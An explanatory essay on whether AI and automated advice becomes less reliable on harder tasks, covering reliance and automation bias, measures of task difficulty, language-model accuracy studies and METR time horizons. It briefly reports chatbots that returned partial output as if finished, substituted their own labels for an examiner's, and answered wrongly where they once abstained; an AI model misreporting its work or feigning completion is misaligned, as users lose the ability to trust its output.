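# The reliability of automated advice on hard tasks

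## Automated advice and the argument against accepting it on hard tasks

A decision support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the final decision. Pilots and doctors have used such systems for decades. Much of the public can now get automated advice from chatbots built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies. A common worry is that the advice is worst on hard tasks, where people most want help, and that accepting it there without checking it is therefore unwise.

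Pilots often have to leave their planned route because a storm has moved, a runway has closed or a passenger has fallen ill. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an early program that helped them choose a new one. It showed current and forecast weather on a map, let the pilot compare up to four routes, and calculated fuel, arrival times and the most economical altitudes for each. In its most automatic version, it also proposed a detour as soon as it detected a problem, by searching for a path to the original destination free of turbulence and rain. The pilot could fly that route, ask for another under looser limits, or draw one by hand.

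The program was what engineers call brittle. It worked well in situations its designers had foreseen but could fail badly in others. It did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so it counted a route as clear even when the route would be clear only if the forecast held.

According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, a traditional clinical decision support system matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised body of medical knowledge and gives the clinician a recommendation. The first such systems date from the 1970s. A familiar later example is the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact.

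A person who asks a chatbot what is causing their symptoms is getting decision support too. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, though this is the company's own count and covers all healthcare questions, not only diagnosis.

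The pilot had years of training and could see the weather data on the same screen as the suggested route. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a stomach pain may have neither the training nor the data to check its plausible answer.

### Reliability and reliance

In this section, an adviser is any system that gives a recommendation. Its reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct under stated conditions, and it can vary greatly with those conditions. For example, a hypothetical adviser answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its overall reliability is 88%, but someone who relied on that figure when asking a hard question would greatly overestimate the chance of getting a correct answer.

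Reliance is the behaviour of following a recommendation, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Pew Research Center reports that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. This finding measures users' attitudes, not how often they acted on the information or how often it was right.

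People can err by following a wrong recommendation (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Underreliance can arise when a prescribing system produces so many alerts of little relevance that clinicians stop attending to them, including the ones that matter. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes calls to make alerts more relevant for this reason.

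Measuring these errors is less simple than defining them. In most recent experiments people first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view looks only at whether the advice and the final answer were correct. A newer view, which they trace to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, sets aside the cases in which the person and the adviser were both right or both wrong from the start, because agreement there may be mere overlap. The two views sort the main cases like this:

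| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Newer view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect reliance on the adviser |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the adviser |
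| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The first row complicates any claim about hard tasks. If people working alone are wrong more often on hard tasks, more cases will fall in that row when the adviser is wrong too. Overreliance, as traditionally defined, will then rise with difficulty even if the advice hasn't changed anyone's mind. A study that reports such a rise is much more informative if it also recorded what people thought before they saw the advice.

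There is also less evidence about hard tasks than the number of studies suggests. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and note that researchers in this field often don't measure task difficulty. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or paid online participants, so the review covers few experts working on their own hard problems.

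### Automation bias and complacency

Overreliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one process that can produce it. Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for information and checking. A doctor who reads all the test results carefully and still agrees with an automated system's wrong diagnosis has overrelied on the system, but not because of automation bias. This distinction matters on hard tasks because a prompt to look again may help someone who never checked the advice, but will do little for someone who checked and could not tell it was wrong.

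Automation bias leads to two types of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot accepts a detour that runs too close to a storm. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared.

Errors of commission and errors of omission are harder to tell apart with a language model. A chatbot has no alarm whose silence a user could misread, but it can list four possible causes of a headache and leave out the serious one. A user who accepts one of the four makes both errors at once, by accepting a wrong cause and never considering the serious one.

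Complacency is closely related to automation bias. An operator who is complacent monitors an automated system too little and so misses its faults. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of both, which researchers had mostly treated separately. It found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, while automation bias appears when people make decisions with an imperfect aid. They argue that the two overlap because attention plays a central part in both.

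Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, which counts against the reply that experienced people will know better. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The review predates chatbots by more than a decade, so its findings about cockpit and control-room automation may not fully apply to a system that answers in fluent prose.

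### The argument in four premises

The case against accepting advice on hard tasks has four premises:

1. Advice is less accurate on harder tasks.
2. People follow advice more on harder tasks.
3. People catch fewer of the adviser's errors on harder tasks.
4. The adviser's stated confidence does not fall enough on harder tasks to warn them.

Therefore, people should not accept advice on hard tasks unchecked.

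"Hard" is ambiguous here, since a task can be hard because it has many interacting parts or because two plausible answers are close together. The argument works only if its premises hold for the same kind of difficulty, and it isn't obvious that they do.

The flight planner gives some reason to expect the first premise to hold. Layton and colleagues observe that complex tasks tend to involve more than the software's model of the world covers, so the software fails in situations nobody planned for. But tasks that are hard for a person can be easy for a machine, such as working out the most economical altitude for every leg of a long flight.

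The second premise is that people accept more advice on hard tasks. The third is that their discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, gets worse, so the gap between how often they follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice narrows as tasks get harder. The second could be true and the third false if people accepted more advice on hard tasks but still rejected most of the bad advice.

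If *r* is the adviser's reliability and *f* is the share of its wrong recommendations that people follow, then the share of all decisions that end in a followed error is (1 − *r*) × *f*. To take invented numbers, if *r* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.3 on easy tasks, the result is 1.5%. If *r* drops to 0.6 and *f* doubles to 0.6 on hard tasks, the result is 24%. Because the two quantities are multiplied, a moderate change in each can produce a large change in the result. The argument can also hold without the premise that people follow wrong advice more often on hard tasks. If they followed it equally often at every level of difficulty, a fall in reliability alone would still produce more followed errors.

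The fourth premise is that an adviser's confidence does not fall enough on hard tasks to warn its users. If an adviser that is right 60% of the time also states about 60% confidence, its users can accept the confident answers and look into the others. They could then replace the general rule about hard tasks with a narrower one, to check when the adviser signals doubt. The premise can be true even if the adviser does express more doubt on hard questions, because a drop in confidence from 95% to 90% is little help when accuracy has fallen from 95% to 60%. Some advisers also leave uncertainty out of their calculations. The flight planner did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so its suggested route could not include a warning about it.

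### What the conclusion leaves open

The conclusion is that people should not accept advice on hard tasks without checking it. The four premises do not support the stronger conclusion that people should ignore such advice altogether. A person who ignores an adviser that is right on 60% of hard questions loses all of its correct answers. Even a doubtful recommendation can be worth investigating, as when a patient asks a doctor about a chatbot's suggestion.

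Whether a person uses advice or accepts it unchecked can depend on what they ask for. In the Pew Research Center survey, 22% of adults said they use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A clinician has already examined the patient in the first case, but in the second, wrong reassurance from the chatbot can mean that no clinician ever does.

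Even the weaker conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, partly because the argument does not compare the adviser with a person working alone. All four premises describe how things get worse as tasks get harder, but people working alone presumably get worse too. If the adviser is right on 60% of hard questions and the person alone on 45%, always accepting the advice beats working alone by 15 percentage points, and following the advice more on hard tasks (the second premise) may be sensible. If the person alone would be right on 75%, following the advice more is a mistake.

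The argument also holds only if checking improves accuracy. A check can miss bad advice or lead someone to reject good advice. Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that a check replaces with the right answer, and *d* the share of right recommendations that it replaces with a wrong one. Checking improves accuracy only if (1 − *r*) × *c* is greater than *r* × *d*. If reliability *r* is 0.6, a check that corrects a quarter of the errors adds 10 percentage points to accuracy. If it also overturns a fifth of the correct answers, it loses 12, which leaves accuracy 2 points lower than if the person had accepted every recommendation.

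Difficulty affects this calculation in two opposing ways. At a reliability of 0.95, *c* must be more than 19 times *d* for a check to be worthwhile, while at 0.6 it must be more than 1.5 times *d*, so the case for checking is stronger when advice is less reliable. But the third premise implies that *c* is low on hard tasks, at least when the check is the person thinking it over again. That premise is part of the reason for wanting a check, but it also casts doubt on the easiest one. A laboratory test or a second clinician does not depend on the person's own judgement in the same way, though it costs more and takes longer.

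## What makes a task hard

A task can be hard because it has many parts, because its plausible answers are close together, because nobody can know the outcome yet, or because the person doing it is overloaded. It can also feel hard for none of these reasons. Experiments on advice have used several of these meanings of "hard", so they do not always test the same claim.

### Task complexity

In *Task complexity*, Wood (1986) set out a model that later researchers still use. In this model, every task has a product (what the person must produce), acts (the steps needed to produce it) and information cues (the facts the person judges by). For someone planning a trip, the product is the plan, choosing a train is an act and a fare is a cue. Wood derived three dimensions of complexity from these. Component complexity is how much distinct information the task involves. Coordinative complexity concerns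 the steps and how they fit together. Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps change during the work.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, turned the dimensions into counts for tasks in which a person decides with help from an AI system. In their example, someone predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, using seven facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, and the system's prediction as an eighth cue. The person makes a first decision, looks at the prediction and then makes a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes along the way, so the task scores (8, 3, 0).

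Trip planning can be much simpler or much more complex than this. *Data underlying the publication*, by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, describes a later experiment in which people looked for the best trip given factors such as budget, travel time and mode of transport. The two trips below are invented but use the same factors. In both, the goal is the fastest trip within the budget.

| | Easy version | Hard version |
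|---|---|---|
| Trip | One journey, by train or coach | Four journeys (three cities, then home), each by train, coach or plane |
| Component | 5 cues: a price and a duration for each option, plus the budget | 25 cues: a price and a duration for each of 12 options, plus the budget |
| Coordinative | 2 steps: choose, then check the price | 5 steps: choose four times, then check the total |
| Dynamic | 0: nothing changes | 2: two fares change during the planning |

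The easy version has two possible plans and the hard version has 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

The second trip is hard partly because all four journeys share one budget, which these counts don't reflect. A flight on the first journey may leave only enough money for coaches on the rest. If each journey had its own budget, there would be 28 cues instead of 25 and eight steps instead of five, because the traveller would have to check four prices separately. The trip would score higher on two dimensions but be easier, because the traveller could settle each journey without thinking about the others.

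In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) argue that complexity depends on how many cues a person has to process in parallel, so the total number of cues is a poor guide. They tested this on data from 294 university students who had tried to control four simulated systems by adjusting inputs to reach target outputs. The results suggested that, for this sort of task, the largest number of dependencies of any single output was a more promising indicator of complexity than the total number of variables or relationships.

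It is also unclear how to combine the dimensions. Wood's overall measure is a weighted sum of the three, but Salimzadeh and colleagues kept them separate because they saw no evident way to relate them. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) did choose weights, and combined Wood's framework with three others to score 4,238 decision scenarios written by language models. The scores separated scenarios meant to be simple from those meant to be complex. But they also had a correlation of 0.86 with text length, even after controlling for intended complexity, so a high score could partly reflect wordiness.

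*Towards a Dynamic Theory of Enacted Complexity* points out a further limit of all such scores. Researchers cannot observe complexity directly, so they build indicators from an idealised description of the task. Someone who has made the four-leg trip before may know that the plane is too expensive on every leg and ignore a third of the options, but the score would be the same for them as for a newcomer.

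### How rarely experiments have considered complexity

Salimzadeh and colleagues applied their counts to 127 articles on people making decisions with AI systems, published between January 2019 and August 2022 at conferences and in journals on human-computer interaction. They cite only three that considered complexity when designing their tasks. By their account, one found that people and AI systems performed worse together as the number of visible features grew, and another found that people struggled to detect errors when they saw more features. The third found no effect of complexity on performance, which Salimzadeh and colleagues attribute to participants learning as they went.

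For the rest, the survey could only score the tasks after the fact. Excluding outliers, the average task had 6.9 information cues. The task with the fewest cues had one and asked participants to judge from a video clip whether a person's mind had wandered. One outlier, which asked for predictions about both loans and reoffending and used elaborate charts, had 132. Hardly any tasks changed while people worked on them, with 95% scoring between 0 and 2 for dynamic complexity. This leaves a gap in the evidence on cockpit decisions, because the weather can change while the pilot is deciding.

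Complexity was also correlated with the stakes and the expertise a task required. More than 93% of the tasks with few cues had low stakes and needed no specialist knowledge, while tasks with many cues tended to have high stakes and need expertise. If people in one experiment follow advice about a complex medical case more often than people in another follow advice about a simple picture, the reason may be their lack of medical knowledge rather than the number of cues. An experiment that varies complexity while holding the subject and the stakes fixed avoids this problem, but the survey found very few such experiments.

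The counting rules also produce some odd scores. The adviser's prediction counts as a cue, and so does an explanation of it, so help makes a task more complex by this measure. One reoffending task went from 12 cues with no explanation to 14 with certain kinds of explanation. Each repeated case also counts as at least one step, so an experiment with 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory scored 420 for coordinative complexity. That score mostly reflects the length of the session, not the difficulty of any single question.

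### Decision difficulty

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) uses mazes and medical images to separate complexity from decision difficulty, its term for how hard it is to choose between plausible answers. A large maze has many junctions and dead ends, but a person who keeps at it will find a path and can be sure that it works. A medical scan may take only one step to judge, yet two competent doctors may disagree about it. The four-leg trip is like the maze. It is tedious to work out, but a patient traveller can find the fastest trip within the budget.

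Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of decision difficulty for an experiment on whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. The researchers first asked participants to rate the difficulty of each choice, but the ratings drifted. Someone might give the first three biographies the lowest difficulty rating, then read an even easier one and wish they had rated the others higher. The question also distracted people from the task.

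They settled on disagreement instead. People classified the biographies without any advice, and the researchers calculated

*d* = 1 − (*a* − *a*_min) / (1 − *a*_min)

where *a* is the share of people who chose the commonest answer and *a*_min is the lowest value that share can take. With five options *a*_min is 0.2, because if people spread evenly over all five, each answer gets a fifth of them. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers look like random guesses. If 60% choose the commonest answer, then *d* = 1 − (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5.

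The correction for the number of options matters because 60% agreement indicates a clear favourite among five answers but is close to an even split between two. With two options, *a*_min is 0.5, so the same 60% agreement gives *d* = 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

The score measures how much people disagree but not whether they are right, an important limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a patient has a rare disease that looks almost exactly like a common one, and 90% of doctors, choosing among five diagnoses, pick the common one. The score is 0.125, so the case counts as easy even though nearly all the doctors are wrong. An adviser that names the rare disease will look obviously mistaken, and people may reject its advice without considering it.

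The measure *d* also does not reflect how the less popular answers are distributed. If 60% of people choose one profession, *d* is 0.5 whether the other 40% all choose a second profession or scatter evenly over the remaining four. The first pattern suggests two serious candidates, and the second looks more like one good answer plus some guessing or carelessness.

The score also depends on who answers. A scan that divides a group of students might get the same reading from every radiologist. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by using 12 volunteers only to pick a suitable spread of biographies, then recalculating the scores from the participants' own answers.

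### Uncertainty and workload

Uncertainty about the outcome is different from both complexity and decision difficulty. Suppose that nine in ten patients with a certain condition recover within a month. Every doctor predicts recovery, so there is no disagreement and *d* is 0. One prediction in ten will still be wrong, and more care or skill won't change that unless someone finds new information that identifies the patients who won't recover in that time. The best achievable score on such tasks is below 100% for both people and machines.

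This differs from dynamic complexity, though both involve the future. A fare that changes while the traveller is planning adds to dynamic complexity, but the traveller can see the new fare before booking. Even after finishing the plan, the traveller still doesn't know whether the train will break down. The reoffending task scores 0 for dynamic complexity because none of the facts change during the decision, but the event to be predicted lies up to two years ahead.

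Workload is the demand on a person at a given time, and it can be high even when every individual task is simple. Salimzadeh and colleagues warn that long runs of cases can cause mental fatigue and worsen performance. Someone answering two hundred equally easy questions may therefore make more careless errors at the end than at the beginning. Other duties also compete for attention, so a pilot talking to air traffic control might miss a fault in a suggested route that they would easily notice at a quieter moment. How long a task takes a person is a separate measure, since a slow task can be undemanding.

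### Hard for whom

Beckmann and Goode argue that complexity belongs to the task and the situation in which someone does it, while difficulty belongs to the person. The two differ partly because prior knowledge lets a person treat several cues as one familiar pattern. They also warn against inferring complexity from poor performance alone. If a feature of a task counts as complex only because people do badly when it is present, then complexity just means difficulty, and saying that people do badly on complex tasks adds no information.

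A program can fail on tasks that people find easy. Zhang and colleagues used 14 biographies that their program had classified wrongly, with difficulty scores from 0.1 to 0.66. A score of 0.1 means that about 92% of people working alone gave the same answer. So the program failed on a case that people found almost obvious, as well as on cases where fewer than half agreed. The researchers chose the 14 for the program's errors and for a spread of difficulty, so the sample doesn't show how often difficulty for the program differs from difficulty for people.

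How hard a task feels to a person may not match other measures of its difficulty. This feeling matters because it affects whether people follow advice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Parkes, who found that felt difficulty, not objective complexity, led people to rely more on a decision aid.

An adviser's measured accuracy on hard questions can depend on how "hard" is defined. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A researcher ranks the questions by difficulty and compares the adviser's accuracy on the easier and harder halves. A different definition of "hard" can change the ranking, and so the accuracy in each half, even though the answers stay the same.

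| Ranking of the questions | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half |
|---|---|---|
| By how much people disagree when working alone | 80% | 80% |
| By how hard people say the questions feel | 88% | 72% |
| By whether the adviser got them wrong | 100% | 60% |

The claim that advice is less accurate on hard tasks is false under the first ranking and true under the second. Under the third it is true by definition, so it is uninformative. That version is also useless as a warning, because a person would need to know which answers were wrong to know which questions were hard.

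How often people follow wrong advice also depends on whether the same tasks are hard for both the adviser and the person. In the earlier invented example they were, and people followed wrong advice in 24% of decisions on hard tasks. If the adviser's reliability instead falls to 60% on tasks that people find easy, people may still follow only 30% of its errors, which would be 12% of decisions. On tasks that feel hard to people but are easy for the adviser, reliability stays at 95%, so people who feel unsure and follow the advice are mostly following good advice. Even if they follow 60% of the errors, they follow wrong advice in only 3% of decisions.

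## How the accuracy of AI advice changes with difficulty

Researchers can test the first premise, that advice is less accurate on harder tasks, without a human decision-maker. They give an AI system questions of known difficulty and count how many it answers correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 this way. Those models are now obsolete, but the study is still useful because it tied difficulty to how hard people expect questions to be and counted wrong answers separately from refusals.

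### Questions that people expect to find hard

The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which the BigScience research project developed openly. The tasks were to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions, and rearrange information, for example by turning a patient's history into an alphabetical list of prescribed drugs. Each question had 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

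To compare such different questions, the researchers looked for a feature of each kind that matched how hard people expected the questions to be: the number of carries for sums, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city was for cities. They converted these features to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35 on this scale, and one seven-letter anagram scores 50.

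The scale measures expected difficulty, which is what people must rely on when deciding whether to check an answer. It also avoids the circular reasoning of ranking questions by the models' own mistakes.

Every model gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong except for BLOOM on addition. So within one kind of question, a person's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to the answer's accuracy.

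However, the models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest ones. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

People could learn where to start checking a model's answers if it got everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Zhou and colleagues scored the models on how closely they came to this pattern, and found no clear improvement in the larger or more heavily trained ones. They later collected examples of the same unevenness in newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked the examples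 by hand, so the collection doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers were either explicit abstentions, such as "I don't know", or text that did not address the question. Early models often produced the latter. Developers then trained their models on human feedback to follow instructions, and avoidance fell sharply, almost to nothing in GPT-4. Both correct and incorrect answers became more common.

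Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and avoids the other 50. A newer model answers 60 correctly and 38 wrongly, and avoids two. The newer model gives twice as many correct answers, but someone who accepts every answer now acts on 38 errors instead of 20. Reliability, measured as the share of given answers that are correct, rises only from 60% to 61%.

Abstention would still be a useful warning if models abstained more on hard questions. In this study they mostly did not. There were a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty, but wrong answers usually increased faster than avoidant ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training had penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain. (A model can also warn its user by stating low confidence, which is a separate question.)

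The paper's second human study tested whether people could make up for the models' errors. Participants judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, calling a wrong output correct, was rare enough to be safe only on easy sums and across a wider range of difficulty on anagrams. Anyone can check that the letters of "yummy" match the jumble, but checking which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea requires a map and population figures.

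Participants recognised when questions were hard but did not reject outputs often enough to offset the models' higher error rate on them. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The participants were mostly non-experts judging outputs for a survey, with no decision of their own at stake, so the result does not show how often a specialist would act on a wrong output.

### Success against task length

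METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its original paper on the method, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

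METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates time horizons. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average attempt the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times is used as each task's length. An AI agent, which is a model with tools such as the ability to run code, then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

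The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model it added to its chart in May 2026, was at least 16 hours. For illustration, take *h* as exactly 16 hours and suppose that the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. Then *b* is about 0.84, and the curve gives a 91% chance of success at one hour, 76% at four hours and 36% at 32 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts METR's 80% figure for this model at four hours, which would make the curve slightly steeper, with 94% at one hour and 33% at 32.

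The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent that completed every task up to 16 hours and none beyond would have the same horizon at both levels. Real agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, and Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

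Few people would follow advice that is right half the time if a mistake could do serious harm. On the illustrative curve, tasks with a 99% chance of success are about four minutes long, but that figure is calculated from the curve, not measured. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The 50% success rate on the curve is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 reached that rate at a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Asking such a system to try again might help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails.

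### Limits of the time horizons

Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind its May 2026 chart, because the best models fail too few of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the estimates changed somewhat, but most stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

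Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences to argue that such tasks are too unlike real work to support large claims about AI. None involves dealing with other agents, for example, and few penalise mistakes heavily. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

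Naam estimates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's figures are higher partly because it times contractors who are new to each project. An expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI could correspond to well over two hours on METR's scale. But Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data for current models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, more than this difference can explain.

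These results are also hard to apply to advice because finishing a piece of software differs from recommending a decision. They are most relevant to advice that depends on a long chain of work, such as a plan for a trip with several connected journeys. They are less relevant when the decision itself is difficult, because the time a person takes is a poor measure of that difficulty.

METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical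 arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that judgement is a weak point, but they do not show how accuracy changes between easy and hard judgements.

### Why accuracy falls

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. The simplest explanation is that errors compound. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only about 37%.

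Small improvements in the success rate of each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. Raising the rate from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. This may help explain how the length of tasks a model can complete can grow quickly even when the model seems only slightly better at each step.

The measured gap between the horizons is larger than compounding alone would produce. If the number of steps grew in proportion to task length, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon under the formula. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model, as they did for GPT-5.

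The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the model makes no errors on half of all tasks and has an error rate of 2% per step on the other half. It then completes 57% of 100-step tasks overall, rather than the 37% the formula gives, but only 13% of those in the harder half.

If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do damage, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 90%. Such recovery can happen in programming, where a mistake often produces an error message that the agent can use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool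 use.

Mistakes are harder to correct when the system gets no signal that it has made one. A chatbot that misjudges a symptom receives no error message, and the user may not know enough to object. Some mistakes also cannot be undone once someone has acted on them. Few of METR's tasks penalise mistakes heavily, so its results may overstate how reliable AI is for decisions of this kind.

Rare cases can be hard even when they involve only one step. One explanation is that language models learn from text, and people write much more about common diseases and large cities than about rare diseases and small towns. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on the city questions fell as the city became less well known. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because questions about obscure places may also be harder in other ways. A better test would compare questions that differ only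 in how often the relevant facts appear in the training text.

Accuracy may also depend on whether a person gives all the facts at once. Someone with a stomach pain might mention the pain first, a new medicine two messages later and a history of ulcers only at the end. If the chatbot suggests a cause after the first message, that suggestion becomes part of the text it uses to write later replies, and those replies may build on it instead of starting again. METR's tasks and the questions from Zhou and colleagues give the system a complete problem at the start, so their results could overstate accuracy in conversations where the facts come out gradually.

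### The jagged frontier

How hard people find a task is a much poorer guide to AI accuracy across different kinds of task than within one kind. A model may do well on one task and badly on another that a person would find no harder. People often call this uneven boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied much more between kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of this 54-point gap may be due to task length, since the kinds of work may also differ in how long they take.

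Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The length of a task alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a researcher should trust the result.

Chatbots can also make mistakes on tedious work that needs little skill. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked 12 chatbots to fill in a table with eight facts about each of 60 questions in a medical exam, such as the question's type, score and topic. Each chatbot did this three times in May and June 2026. Five got all eight facts right for more than 90% of the questions on average, while the other seven scored below 70%.

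Many of the low scores came from failed runs rather than wrong answers. Three chatbots made no mistakes in the runs they completed but failed at least one run entirely because they refused or hit a technical limit. Those failures are obvious to the user, but others are easier to miss. One chatbot returned only five of the 60 questions each time, as if it had finished, and on one question four chatbots replaced the examiner's label with their own.

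Accuracy was lower on the harder, more open-ended parts even of this clerical task, which most people would consider safe to delegate. Across completed runs, accuracy was 100% for the type and score of each question but 88.2% for the topic that the question tested.

Some tasks that people find hard are easy for machines. People expect almost everyone to fail at adding two 100-digit numbers, but an ordinary computer program does it without error. Zhou and colleagues excluded language models that hand such work to other software. A chatbot that passed sums to a suitable program could be just as accurate on long ones as on short ones, so accuracy need not fall with difficulty where an exact procedure exists and the adviser can use it.

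### Whether progress removes the decline

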